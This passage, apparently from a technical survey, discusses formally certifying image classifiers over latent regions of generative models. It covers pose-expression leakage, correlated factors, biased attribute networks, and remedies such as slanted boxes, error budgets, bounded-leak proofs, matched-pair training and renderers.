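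In the basic version of EG3D, changing the camera angle can also change the face. Rendering is slow, so EG3D renders a small image and enlarges it with a trained network, which can alter the face differently at each angle. This network is trained to produce images that a discriminator, given the camera position, judges to match the photographs. If smiles are more common at some angles in the photographs, the network can add smiles at those angles.

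Chan and colleagues made two changes. They showed the discriminator the small render alongside the enlarged image, which discourages the enlarging network from changing the expression. They also gave the camera position to the network that creates the head, so that it could learn which expressions go with which angles. They keep this input fixed when they later move the camera around a finished head. To measure the leak, they tracked the smile through a video of each head and computed its standard deviation across the frames.

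| Version | Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) | Variation in smile |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5.5 | 0.069 |
| With the small render shown to the discriminator | 6.5 | 0.054 |
| With the camera position as a second input too | 4.7 | 0.031 |

In the middle row, the smile became steadier, but the images matched the photographs less well. Chan and colleagues suggest this may be because the model could no longer reproduce the correlation between pose and expression. The second input gave the model a legitimate way to reproduce it, and both numbers improved.

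The variation fell by 55%, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate appearance from pose. The heads can also have concave eye sockets, which make the eyes seem to follow the camera, so the apparent gaze changes with the angle.

A verifier applied to this generator would have to vary the rendering camera and hold the other camera input fixed. Entering the same interval for both would put the correlated smiles back into the certified set.

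### Training on correlated factors

With photographs, nobody knows the true factors or can change how strongly they are correlated. Träuble and colleagues could do both, because they used rendered scenes. They chose two factors, c₁ and c₂, and drew training images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, measured as a fraction of each factor's range, and also trained on uncorrelated data. At σ = 0.2, images in which the factors are half a range apart occur only about 4% as often as images in which they match. At σ = 0.7 the figure is 77%.

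For each combination of data set and correlation strength, they trained six kinds of VAE with six settings and five random seeds, which makes 180 models per combination and 4,260 in the whole study. The model described earlier, which mixed object size with viewing angle, was trained at the strongest correlation and had the best DCI score of its 180. The matrix of importances clearly shows the mixing, but someone who chose a model by DCI score alone would have chosen this one.

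They also explain why training leads to this. A VAE draws its latent coordinates independently. If one controlled only size and another only angle, the decoder would produce every combination equally freely, including ones that are rare in the data. Probability spent on rare images isn't available for common ones, so the model would fit the data less well. Träuble and colleagues prove that if the true factors are correlated and the latent coordinates are independent, a model that matches the data perfectly must be entangled. (The proof assumes a smooth, invertible map between factors and codes.)

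In the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, entangled and disentangled models fit the data equally well. Correlated factors make the problem worse, because improving the fit then favours leakage. The same should be true of a GAN's Z space, which also has independent coordinates. It needn't be true of W, whose distribution is learned, and this is consistent with the higher DCI scores that Wu and colleagues found there.

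Träuble and colleagues report that the correlation can be undone, either after training with a small number of labels or during training with pairs of images that share some of their factors.

### Concepts that change under latent noise

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, measured how many named properties change when a latent code moves a little in a random direction. They compared concept bottleneck models with a standard classifier on generated images. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those estimates alone.

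To track the concepts, they insert an encoder and a decoder into the middle of a trained generator. The encoder converts the generator's internal values into a vector with two numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the decoder converts this vector back. Small classifiers read the state of each concept from the vector before and after the latent code moves. The results for the standard classifier include these:

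| Size of latent noise, ε | Birds: concepts changed (of 15) | Birds: predictions changed | Objects: concepts changed (of 18) | Objects: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 0.32 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 2.11 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 8.36 | 0.02% |

The birds belong to 200 similar species, and the objects to ten easily distinguished classes of animals and vehicles. At ε = 0.8, nearly half of the object concepts change, but the classifier's output almost always stays the same. A latent ball of that size evidently contains more than slight variations on one picture, even if it is easy to certify.

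A changed prediction for a bird image may be correct. If the generator changes four of the concepts that distinguish species, the correct species may change too, as the diagnosis seemed to in the chest X-rays.

Zhang and colleagues define ε as a limit on the length of the noise vector. For a generator with 512 normally distributed latent coordinates, a step of 0.8 is under 4% of the length of a typical code, so it would be surprising if it caused so many changes. The concept readings may be unstable, or the noise may be larger than the definition implies.

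They also edit concepts directly by swapping the "present" and "absent" numbers. The reported number of changed concepts equals the number swapped, because they count changes in the edited vector rather than the finished image. The count therefore doesn't measure whether changing the wing colour in the vector also changes the beak in the image.

This affects the second of their two kinds of certificate; the first uses the randomised smoothing over latent noise described earlier. They swap each concept at random with a fixed probability, generate an image each time, and take the most common prediction. The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that this prediction stays the same for any set of up to Δ swaps. The bound is attractive because it counts changes in named concepts rather than latent units. But each swap edits a vector inside the generator, so the guarantee also depends on anything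 else the decoder changes in the image as a result. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may differ for real images outside the generator's range.

### Attribute networks with the same correlations

Most of these measurements depend on attribute networks, which are themselves trained on photographs with correlated factors. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick network can give a man with strong lipstick a score on the "no lipstick" side, and their grey-hair network can give a woman with grey hair a score on the "no grey hair" side. They therefore use the change in the score, which follows the visible change better than the score's sign does.

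Using changes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a smile network has learned from its training photographs that turned faces usually smile, and its reading is

s + 0.01p,

where s is the true smile and p the pose in degrees. Along a perfectly clean pose direction, the reading rises by 0.3 over 30 degrees, and the direction appears to leak. Someone might then adjust the direction until the reading stays constant. The true smile along the adjusted direction is −0.01p, so the correction has introduced a slight frown.

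A network's own dependence on pose can also hide a leak. If turned faces smiled less often in its training photographs, its smile reading might be s − 0.02p. This reading stays constant along the direction from the earlier example, which adds 0.02 of smile per degree. Either network could do well on ordinary test photographs, because the correlation it relies on holds there too.

Human ratings are a useful check because people can usually recognise lipstick on a man. But people also rely on correlated cues, and some annotators may judge a face to be female partly because it has long hair.

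### An average and a guarantee for every point

Even if the attributes were measured perfectly, most of these scores would still be averages over many images. They typically show that the leak is small on average over random codes z, whereas a certificate covers every z in B.

The certificate supports the claim about pose only if the leak is small at every point of B. Max-AD doesn't establish this because it takes the maximum over attributes and then averages over images.

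The average amount of smile that a pose direction adds limits the share of faces to which it can add a lot. Suppose a network has a certified score of 0.7 at 30 degrees, and each unit of smile raises the score by 2. Without the added smile, the score stays positive only if the direction added less than 0.35. If the direction adds 0.1 on average at 30 degrees, up to 0.1/0.35 of the faces, or two in seven, could gain 0.35 or more. The claim about pose could therefore be false for more than a quarter of the faces, even if all of them had that certified score.

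Sampling more faces gives a tighter upper limit on the share that leak badly, but it can't guarantee that none do. If someone checks 3,000 random faces and finds no bad leak, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one face in 1,000 leaks badly. This is good evidence about most faces, but a certificate covers a particular latent segment, which is so thin that random codes have zero probability of landing on it. The sample therefore doesn't show whether faces along that segment leak badly.

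Positive and negative changes can also cancel out in an average. The re-scoring table for PGGAN reports signed averages, and the pose direction's effect on eyeglasses is −0.01. The average would be about the same whether the direction never changed eyeglasses or added them to some faces and removed them from slightly more.

Comparing only the two ends of an edit can miss changes in other factors along the way. A face might start neutral, smile at 15 degrees and be neutral again at 30, so its smile scores before and after the turn would be the same. Chan and colleagues' measurement over video frames would detect the smile because it includes the intermediate angles. For a certificate about one face, testing the intermediate points on that face's own segment is more relevant than comparing only the ends.

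## How can a certificate be made to cover imperfectly separated factors?

If a pose direction also adds a slight smile, looking for a cleaner direction may not help much, because the next one will probably also change something besides pose. It may be better to keep the direction and change the region or the theorem, or to build the generator differently. These options usually require more computation or extra photographs.

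### Widening the box and slanting it

In the example of the face that smiles as it turns, a second latent coordinate u cancelled the leak because it changed only the smile. In a real generator, the correcting coordinate will usually leak as well. Suppose

pose = a + 5u, smile = 0.02a + u.

Keeping the smile at zero requires u = −0.02a, which makes the pose a − 0.1a = 0.9a. A box with a up to 30 and u up to 0.6 in either direction therefore contains unsmiling faces only up to 27 degrees. To reach 30 degrees, a has to go up to 33.3 and u down to −0.67. Someone who adds a smile coordinate may therefore also have to lengthen the pose interval, and needs to measure how each coordinate affects each factor.

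A rectangular box also takes in images that nobody asked about, such as the frowning frontal face that caused a false alarm earlier. A slanted region contains fewer of them. Go back to the simpler generator, where u changes only the smile, and set

u = −0.02a + v.

Increasing a now subtracts the measured leak, so v only has to cover the error in that measurement. If the true leak is between 0.018 and 0.022 per degree, the smile left over at 30 degrees is at most 0.06, so v needs to vary by 0.06 either way, which keeps the smile within 0.12 of zero throughout the region. The network with the score 1 − 0.02p + 2s, which failed in the wide box, now scores at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.16 and passes. The pose-sensitive network still fails because the region contains the unsmiling face at 30 degrees. The change of coordinates is linear, so it can go in front of G as an extra layer, and the verifier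 still receives an ordinary box.

Every added coordinate loosens the bounds. Take the toy generator with the bright patch that slides between two pixels, and let a second coordinate v, from −1 to 1, slide it a little further:

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.3z + 0.1v, x₂ = 0.5 − 0.3z − 0.1v.

The margin x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is still 0.2 everywhere. With one coordinate, interval arithmetic proved this margin positive after cutting the range of z into four pieces. With two coordinates, a regular grid needs at least 14 pieces (seven along z times two along v). If every coordinate had to be cut into ten pieces, six coordinates would take a million. Good verifiers use more efficient cuts, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in the worst case. ApproxLine also loses its main advantage, which depends on following a line segment.

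Larger latent regions are also harder to verify on real networks. In one experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, doubling the radius of a latent region for sheared digits cut the number of proofs from 76 to 4 out of 100 and raised the average time from 21 to 103 seconds. Some of the proofs may have been lost because the network really does misclassify images in the larger region. When Hanspal and Lomuscio tried to widen the region in all 32 latent dimensions at once, verification succeeded only for tiny radii and few queries. It therefore seems sensible to add one coordinate for each known leak and no others, although unknown leaks will remain in the certified images.

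### Leaving room for error

Another remedy is to leave the leak in place and require a margin large enough to absorb it. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does this for models such as CLIP, which encode pictures and sentences as vectors of length 1 in a shared space. To classify a picture, such a model compares the picture's vector with the vector of a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and chooses the label whose sentence vector has the highest cosine with the picture's.

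The direction also comes from text, so the method needs neither a generator nor photographs of the variation. The direction runs from one prompt, such as "a photo of a gyoza", towards another, such as "a photo of triangular gyoza". Let q be the picture's vector and ℓ(c) the vector for label c.

1. Call the first prompt's vector e₁. Take the part of the second prompt's vector that is at right angles to e₁, rescale it to length 1, and call it e₂.
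2. Split q into a part in the plane of e₁ and e₂, of length r, and a remainder q⊥ at right angles to that plane.
3. Rotate the part in the plane to an angle φ and leave the remainder alone:

   q(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + q⊥.

4. Subtract the score of a rival label c′ from that of c. Both scores are dot products with q(φ), so the margin is

   A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

   where A = r e₁·(ℓ(c) − ℓ(c′)), B = r e₂·(ℓ(c) − ℓ(c′)) and C = q⊥·(ℓ(c) − ℓ(c′)).

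The margin also equals R cos(φ − ψ) + C, where R = √(A² + B²) and ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). It is zero at φ = ψ ± arccos(−C/R), or nowhere if |C| > R. Finding these zeros for every pair of labels gives every angle at which the answer can change, so the result is exact and needs no splitting.

The error budget is a distance δ. If the vector of a real picture lies within δ of q(φ), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference between their margins to δ‖ℓ(c) − ℓ(c′)‖. The model therefore gives the same answer for every vector within δ as long as, for every rival c′,

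A cos φ + B sin φ + C > δ‖ℓ(c) − ℓ(c′)‖.

For example, let A = 0.06, B = −0.08 and C = 0.05, and let the two label vectors be 0.5 apart. With no budget (δ = 0), the answer holds from φ = 0 to about 67 degrees. With δ = 0.1 it holds to 37 degrees, with δ = 0.2 to 7 degrees, and with δ = 0.3 it holds at no angle. These angles measure rotation in the vector space, not in the picture.

The budget works without a list of factors. If a smile, an earring and a darker background together move the vector by less than δ, the guarantee covers all of them. The budget also gives the path some thickness, which the latent segments in most of the earlier studies lacked.

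The difficulty is choosing δ. Yang and colleagues leave this to the user, because measuring it would take extra annotation and calibration. They tried a range of values, sampled vectors within δ of the path, and found that the network's answer almost always stayed the same where it was certified to. This checks the algebra but doesn't show that real pictures lie within δ of the path.

Their gyoza example gives a rough idea of how large δ might be. The real pictures nearest the "triangular" end of the path have a cosine of about 0.92 with it, which is a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. A photograph of the same dish in a triangular shape might be closer, but a δ of 0.4 would leave no certificate in the numerical example. Once δ reaches 1, the condition fails for every picture, because no margin can exceed the distance between the two label vectors.

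Prompts can also introduce unintended factors. Yang and colleagues warn that the plane will contain other factors if the two prompts differ in more than the intended attribute, so they keep the sentence fixed and change one word. Even a one-word change may introduce other factors. In the gyoza example, the model's answer changes to "samosa" 77% of the way along, and the nearest real pictures at the far end are samosas. The model may be misclassifying triangular gyoza, or the word "triangular" may have moved the vector away from gyoza altogether, in which case "samosa" is the right answer.

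They compare their method with ExactLine, which here joins two images by a straight line in pixel space and finds every point on it where the network's answer changes. Their reference is an arc fitted to the vectors of a sequence of pictures that shows the intended change. They compare the share of this arc on which the answer stays the same with the share that each method gives. The table shows the average differences for viewpoint and illumination in real photographs. In the last column, the prompts still define the plane, but a reference picture sets the end of the range.

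| Variation | ExactLine | End of range from text | End of range from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, aircraft | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Viewpoint, cars | 31.7% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Viewpoint, human actions | 30.1% | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| Viewpoint, pets | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Illumination, textures | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Illumination, human actions | 7.9% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Illumination, food | 7.4% | 6.8% | 5.1% |

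The text version clearly does better than ExactLine overall, though it does worse in a few other tests, such as changes of background for aircraft (14.9% against 13.0%). The advantage is less impressive than it looks, because a straight line between two images is a cross-fade, which is a poor model of a changing viewpoint, and the comparison leaves out methods that use a generator. Yang and colleagues also used the vision-language model itself to help order the real photographs, so the reference isn't independent of what they were testing. They acknowledge that a difference of zero may simply mean that the answer never changed along the reference. Two paths can also have the same share of unchanged answers while showing quite different pictures.

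### Proving that the leak stays small

Most leakage scores are averages, but a verifier can try to prove a limit that holds everywhere in the region. Let h be an attribute network that reads the smile from an image, and z₀ the starting code. The theorem to prove is

*For every z in B, |h(G(z)) − h(G(z₀))| ≤ τ.*

This is an ordinary verification problem with h in place of the classifier, and it can be repeated for lighting, age and any other factor that has an attribute network. With a tolerance τ of 0.1, the proof fails along the original smiling direction because the smile passes 0.1 after 5 degrees. If the direction is corrected so that the smile grows by only 0.003 per degree, it reaches 0.09 at 30 degrees and the proof can succeed.

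The following argument about the value of such a proof is the author's own, not a published result. Suppose the verifier has proved a limit for every listed factor along a latent segment, and has also proved that f is right along it. Suppose too that the pose reading is 0 degrees at one end and 30 at the other. Since the networks are continuous, every reading in between occurs somewhere on the segment. So for each angle from 0 to 30, the certified set contains an image that f gets right, with that pose reading and nearly the same smile and lighting readings as the starting face.

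This is much closer to the sentence that people want to assert, but the readings may be wrong and the leak isn't zero. If the smile network is never off by more than η on these images, the true smile changes by at most τ + 2η. If, in addition, the score of f changes by at most K per unit of smile, then removing the leftover smile lowers the score by at most K(τ + 2η). With several factors, the claim holds at a given pose if the certified score there exceeds

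K₁(τ₁ + 2η₁) + K₂(τ₂ + 2η₂) + …

With K = 2, τ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the certified score has to exceed 0.28. Along the corrected direction, the less pose-sensitive network scores 1 − 0.014p, which is 0.58 at 30 degrees, so the claim about pose follows. The pose-sensitive network scores 1 − 0.044p, which is −0.32 at 30 degrees, and the verifier correctly refuses a proof. (An error in the pose reading needs a slightly longer segment, as before.)

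The weak point is K, because a proof along the pose direction doesn't show how strongly f reacts to a smile. f must also be somewhat robust to smiles, and that needs its own proof. Adding a short coordinate for the smile could provide one, but this widens the box again, though by less than before. The sum has no terms for hair, background or anything else without an attribute network, so the argument assumes that f doesn't react to changes in them.

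An attribute network can also trim a box that is too wide. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that puts classifiers and regressors into specifications, and the same idea suggests this theorem:

*For every z in B, if |h(G(z)) − h(G(z₀))| ≤ τ, then f(G(z)) is right.*

Both networks fail on the plain wide box, where u varies by 0.6 either way. Adding the condition with τ = 0.1 removes the frowning frontal face. The less sensitive network then has a lowest score of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and passes, while the pose-sensitive one still fails at 30 degrees.

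This fails if the attribute network is biased. If its reading is s − 0.02p, the condition keeps faces that smile more as they turn and discards the unsmiling ones. The pose-sensitive network's lowest score is then 0.5, so that network passes. The theorem is also true but useless if no code in the box satisfies the condition, so anyone who uses it should provide examples of codes that do.

When the verifier refutes a limit on the leak between factors, the error may be in either network. The generator may have added a smile while turning the head, or the attribute network may have misclassified a turned head as smiling. The counterexample usually shows which of these happened. A proof could also succeed only because the two networks' errors cancel.

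### Growing a region by repeated proof

It is already possible to prove properties of what small generators produce. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every output from certain latent boxes meets a specification. Their generators produce planned routes, such as paths through a maze or across a road junction, rather than images. The specifications are formulas about positions over time, such as "always stay this far from the walls".

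1. Start from a random code and adjust it until the generated route satisfies the formula comfortably.
2. Put a box of radius 0.01 around that code and ask a verifier whether every route from the box satisfies the formula.
3. If so, increase the radius by 0.005 and try again, until the proof fails or the box touches another one.
4. Repeat from other random codes, and afterwards draw codes only from the proven boxes, in the same relative proportions as before.

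For the maze, only 8% of the original GAN's routes satisfied the formula. At the junction, where the formula required a left turn, 27% did. Ordinary guidance, which adjusts each code without proving anything, raised these figures to 100% and 72%. The certified generators reached 100% in every test, as their certificates guarantee.

The same loop could grow a latent box for pose, with limits on the smile and lighting readings in place of the route formula. Within that box, the name "pose" would be justified, at least according to the attribute networks. The cause of a failure would be harder to identify than it is for routes, because the attribute networks can make errors, while the distance to a wall comes from an exact formula.

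Computation is the main obstacle. One round of verification took about 2 minutes for a GAN and about 120 minutes for a diffusion model, even though the diffusion models used only six steps and the routes had at most 30 points. Giacomarra and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion models' larger latent spaces and more complicated structure. They couldn't run the diffusion model on their three-dimensional task. Interval bound propagation gave bounds too loose to be useful, so they used CROWN, a tighter method. A face generator with tens of thousands of pixels, followed by an attribute network, would be far harder to verify.

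The proven boxes may also lie in regions that are atypical of the original code distribution. Giacomarra and colleagues report that samples from the boxes are at least as typical of that distribution as samples from ordinary guidance. Their figures support this for all four GANs, but for the three diffusion models the samples from the boxes are less typical.

The method also does not guarantee coverage, because it does not search for every code that satisfies the specification. One box might contain poses from 0 to 8 degrees and another from 20 to 30, with no box covering the poses in between. The continuity argument needs a connected region that reaches both ends of the range.

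### Learning one variation from matched pairs

All these remedies start with a generator that has already mixed the factors. Wong and Kolter instead train on pairs of pictures, x and x̃, that differ only in the variation of interest. Such pairs are also the kind of data that, according to Shu and colleagues' theorem, can rule out leakage. The generator takes the photograph x and a code z, and the set for that photograph is

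{G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

One approach uses a conditional VAE. During training, its encoder maps both pictures in a pair, x and x̃, to a code, and its decoder reconstructs x̃ from x and that code. The scene is already in x, so the code mainly has to describe the change. If the two pictures in every pair show the same room under different lighting, the code needs to store little besides the lighting.

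The first of the two coverage conditions, the "necessary subset" property described earlier, requires the set to contain at least one image close to x̃. A worst-case proof needs this property. The second condition, "sufficient likelihood", requires a random code from the set to give x̃ a high enough probability on average, and it matters more to someone who wants to train on random samples from the set.

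Wong and Kolter prove that successful training leads to both properties. The main step for the first is an averaging argument. Suppose the reconstructions have an average squared error of E over codes drawn from a normal distribution, and a ball of some radius contains a share 1 − α of those codes. If every code in the ball had an error above E/(1 − α), the overall average would exceed E. So some code in the ball has an error of at most E/(1 − α). With E = 4 and α = 0.2, for example, the limit is 5. The full theorem also allows the encoder's distribution to differ from the one that defines the set, which makes the radius larger.

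The theorem applies only to pairs on which the errors are that small, so a new photograph needs a separate measurement. The theorem also doesn't limit what else the set contains. A generator whose outputs included every change of lighting, but also changes in the position of the furniture, could meet the first condition perfectly.

For lighting, they used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. A random code from the set reproduced the second picture of a test pair with an average error of 0.049, against 0.006 for the best code. They then trained networks to label the materials in a scene and searched each set for the worst lighting:

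| Training | Ordinary changes of lighting | Worst case, ε = 7.35 | Worst case, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Photographs under all 25 | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst cases from the set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Compared with training on the photographs, training on worst cases raises accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowers accuracy under ordinary lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%. These worst cases come from a search, not a proof, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. Wong and Kolter use randomised smoothing for certified results.

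*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports full proofs over sets of this kind for small pictures with synthetic changes such as blur or fog. Generators often end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, but many verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. The method therefore encloses each sigmoid between straight lines and attempts the proof. If the verifier finds a counterexample that relies on a point off the curve, the method adds a bound made of two line segments to exclude that point and tries again. For one pair of networks and sheared digits, this raised the average provable radius from 0.139 to 0.157 and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

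The results vary widely with the kind of change. At a radius of 0.5, the verifier proved 89 of 100 digits robust to changes in brightness, but only 11 of 100 colour pictures robust to fog. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the generator rescales the radius for each image and each kind of change. Training the classifier on the generator's output raised the share of sheared digits proved robust at radius 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%.

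Sometimes the available pairs share one factor and differ in many others. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) considers a camera on an aircraft above a runway, where the horizontal offset and the yaw matter but the time of day does not. If two pictures have the same offset, training replaces their two values for the offset coordinate with the average, so 2.0 and 2.4 both become 2.2. The network must rebuild both pictures using that shared value, so the other coordinates have to encode whatever differs between them. This training requires knowing which variables a pair has in common, but it doesn't require numerical labels for offset or yaw.

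Valentin proposes tests for the trained coordinates that are worth adopting. One fits a linear model to each true factor and checks that only one coordinate helps to predict it. Another withholds some combinations of factors from training and evaluates the model on them. But the linear test can miss a nonlinear dependence. If the smile is 0.001a² and the pose a runs evenly from −30 to 30, a straight-line fit finds no relation between them, although the smile reaches 0.9 at both ends.

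Matched pairs are easiest to collect for lighting, because a camera on a tripod can photograph the same room all day. For pose, several cameras could photograph one head at the same instant, so the expression would be identical in every picture. But moving the camera isn't quite the same as turning the head, because when a person turns under a fixed lamp, the shadows on her face move and the wall behind her stays where it was.

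### Replacing the learned direction with a renderer

A renderer computes an image from an explicit description of a scene and a camera, so the camera angle is an input with a known meaning. Gaussian splatting is a recent way to build the scene description. It fits many soft coloured blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity, to photographs of one scene taken from many viewpoints. To draw the scene, the renderer projects the blobs into the camera's view, sorts them by distance and blends their colours from front to back. Changing the camera angle doesn't move the blobs, so the mouth can't open as the view changes.

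Abstract Rendering, a method that Yangge Li, Chenxi Ji and colleagues published in 2025, computes bounds on the picture over a range of camera positions. A verifier can pass these bounds through a classifier. Sorting the blobs by depth is one of the difficult steps, because two blobs may swap order as the camera moves. Suppose a white blob (brightness 1) and a black one (brightness 0) cover the same pixel, each with an opacity of 0.8. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8 with the white blob in front, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the black one in front. If the order changes within the range, the bounds have to include both values. Splitting the range into smaller pieces helps, but it takes more computation.

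This is probably the cleanest way to certify a change of viewpoint, but it covers few other factors. An ordinary splat scene has no input for a smile or for age. The lamp's effect is part of the blobs' colours, so the lighting can't vary independently. The head also can't turn while the shoulders and background stay still. A blob's colour can depend on the viewing angle, and if the person moved her lips between photographs, the fit may have absorbed some of that movement into these colours. That would bring back a slight leak from viewpoint into expression. Each fitted scene shows one person, so a claim about a hundred faces needs a hundred sets of photographs.

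### Letting people review the region

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes that people take part in verification by checking both the variation the generator has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds. The thesis compares this with industrial practice, where verification teams and product teams work together to keep revising specifications.

Reviewers could view each image beside the starting face, which makes small changes easier to see. At the 1.2 cents per rating that Balakrishnan and colleagues paid, having five people rate seven attributes on 100 images from one segment would cost $42. Reviewers could start with evenly spaced images. A leak that appears at only a few poses may fall between these, so it would also make sense to search the region for the images with the most extreme attribute readings.

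It is also safer to agree on the region before attempting a proof. If people inspect the region only after a proof fails, they will be tempted to shrink it until the proof succeeds, and the certificate may no longer cover the images that the claim is about.

Reviewers will sometimes decide that a counterexample, such as the frowning frontal face, lies outside the claim. They then need to exclude such images from the specification, perhaps with a limit on the smile reading, and run the verifier again in case the network also fails on images within the claim.
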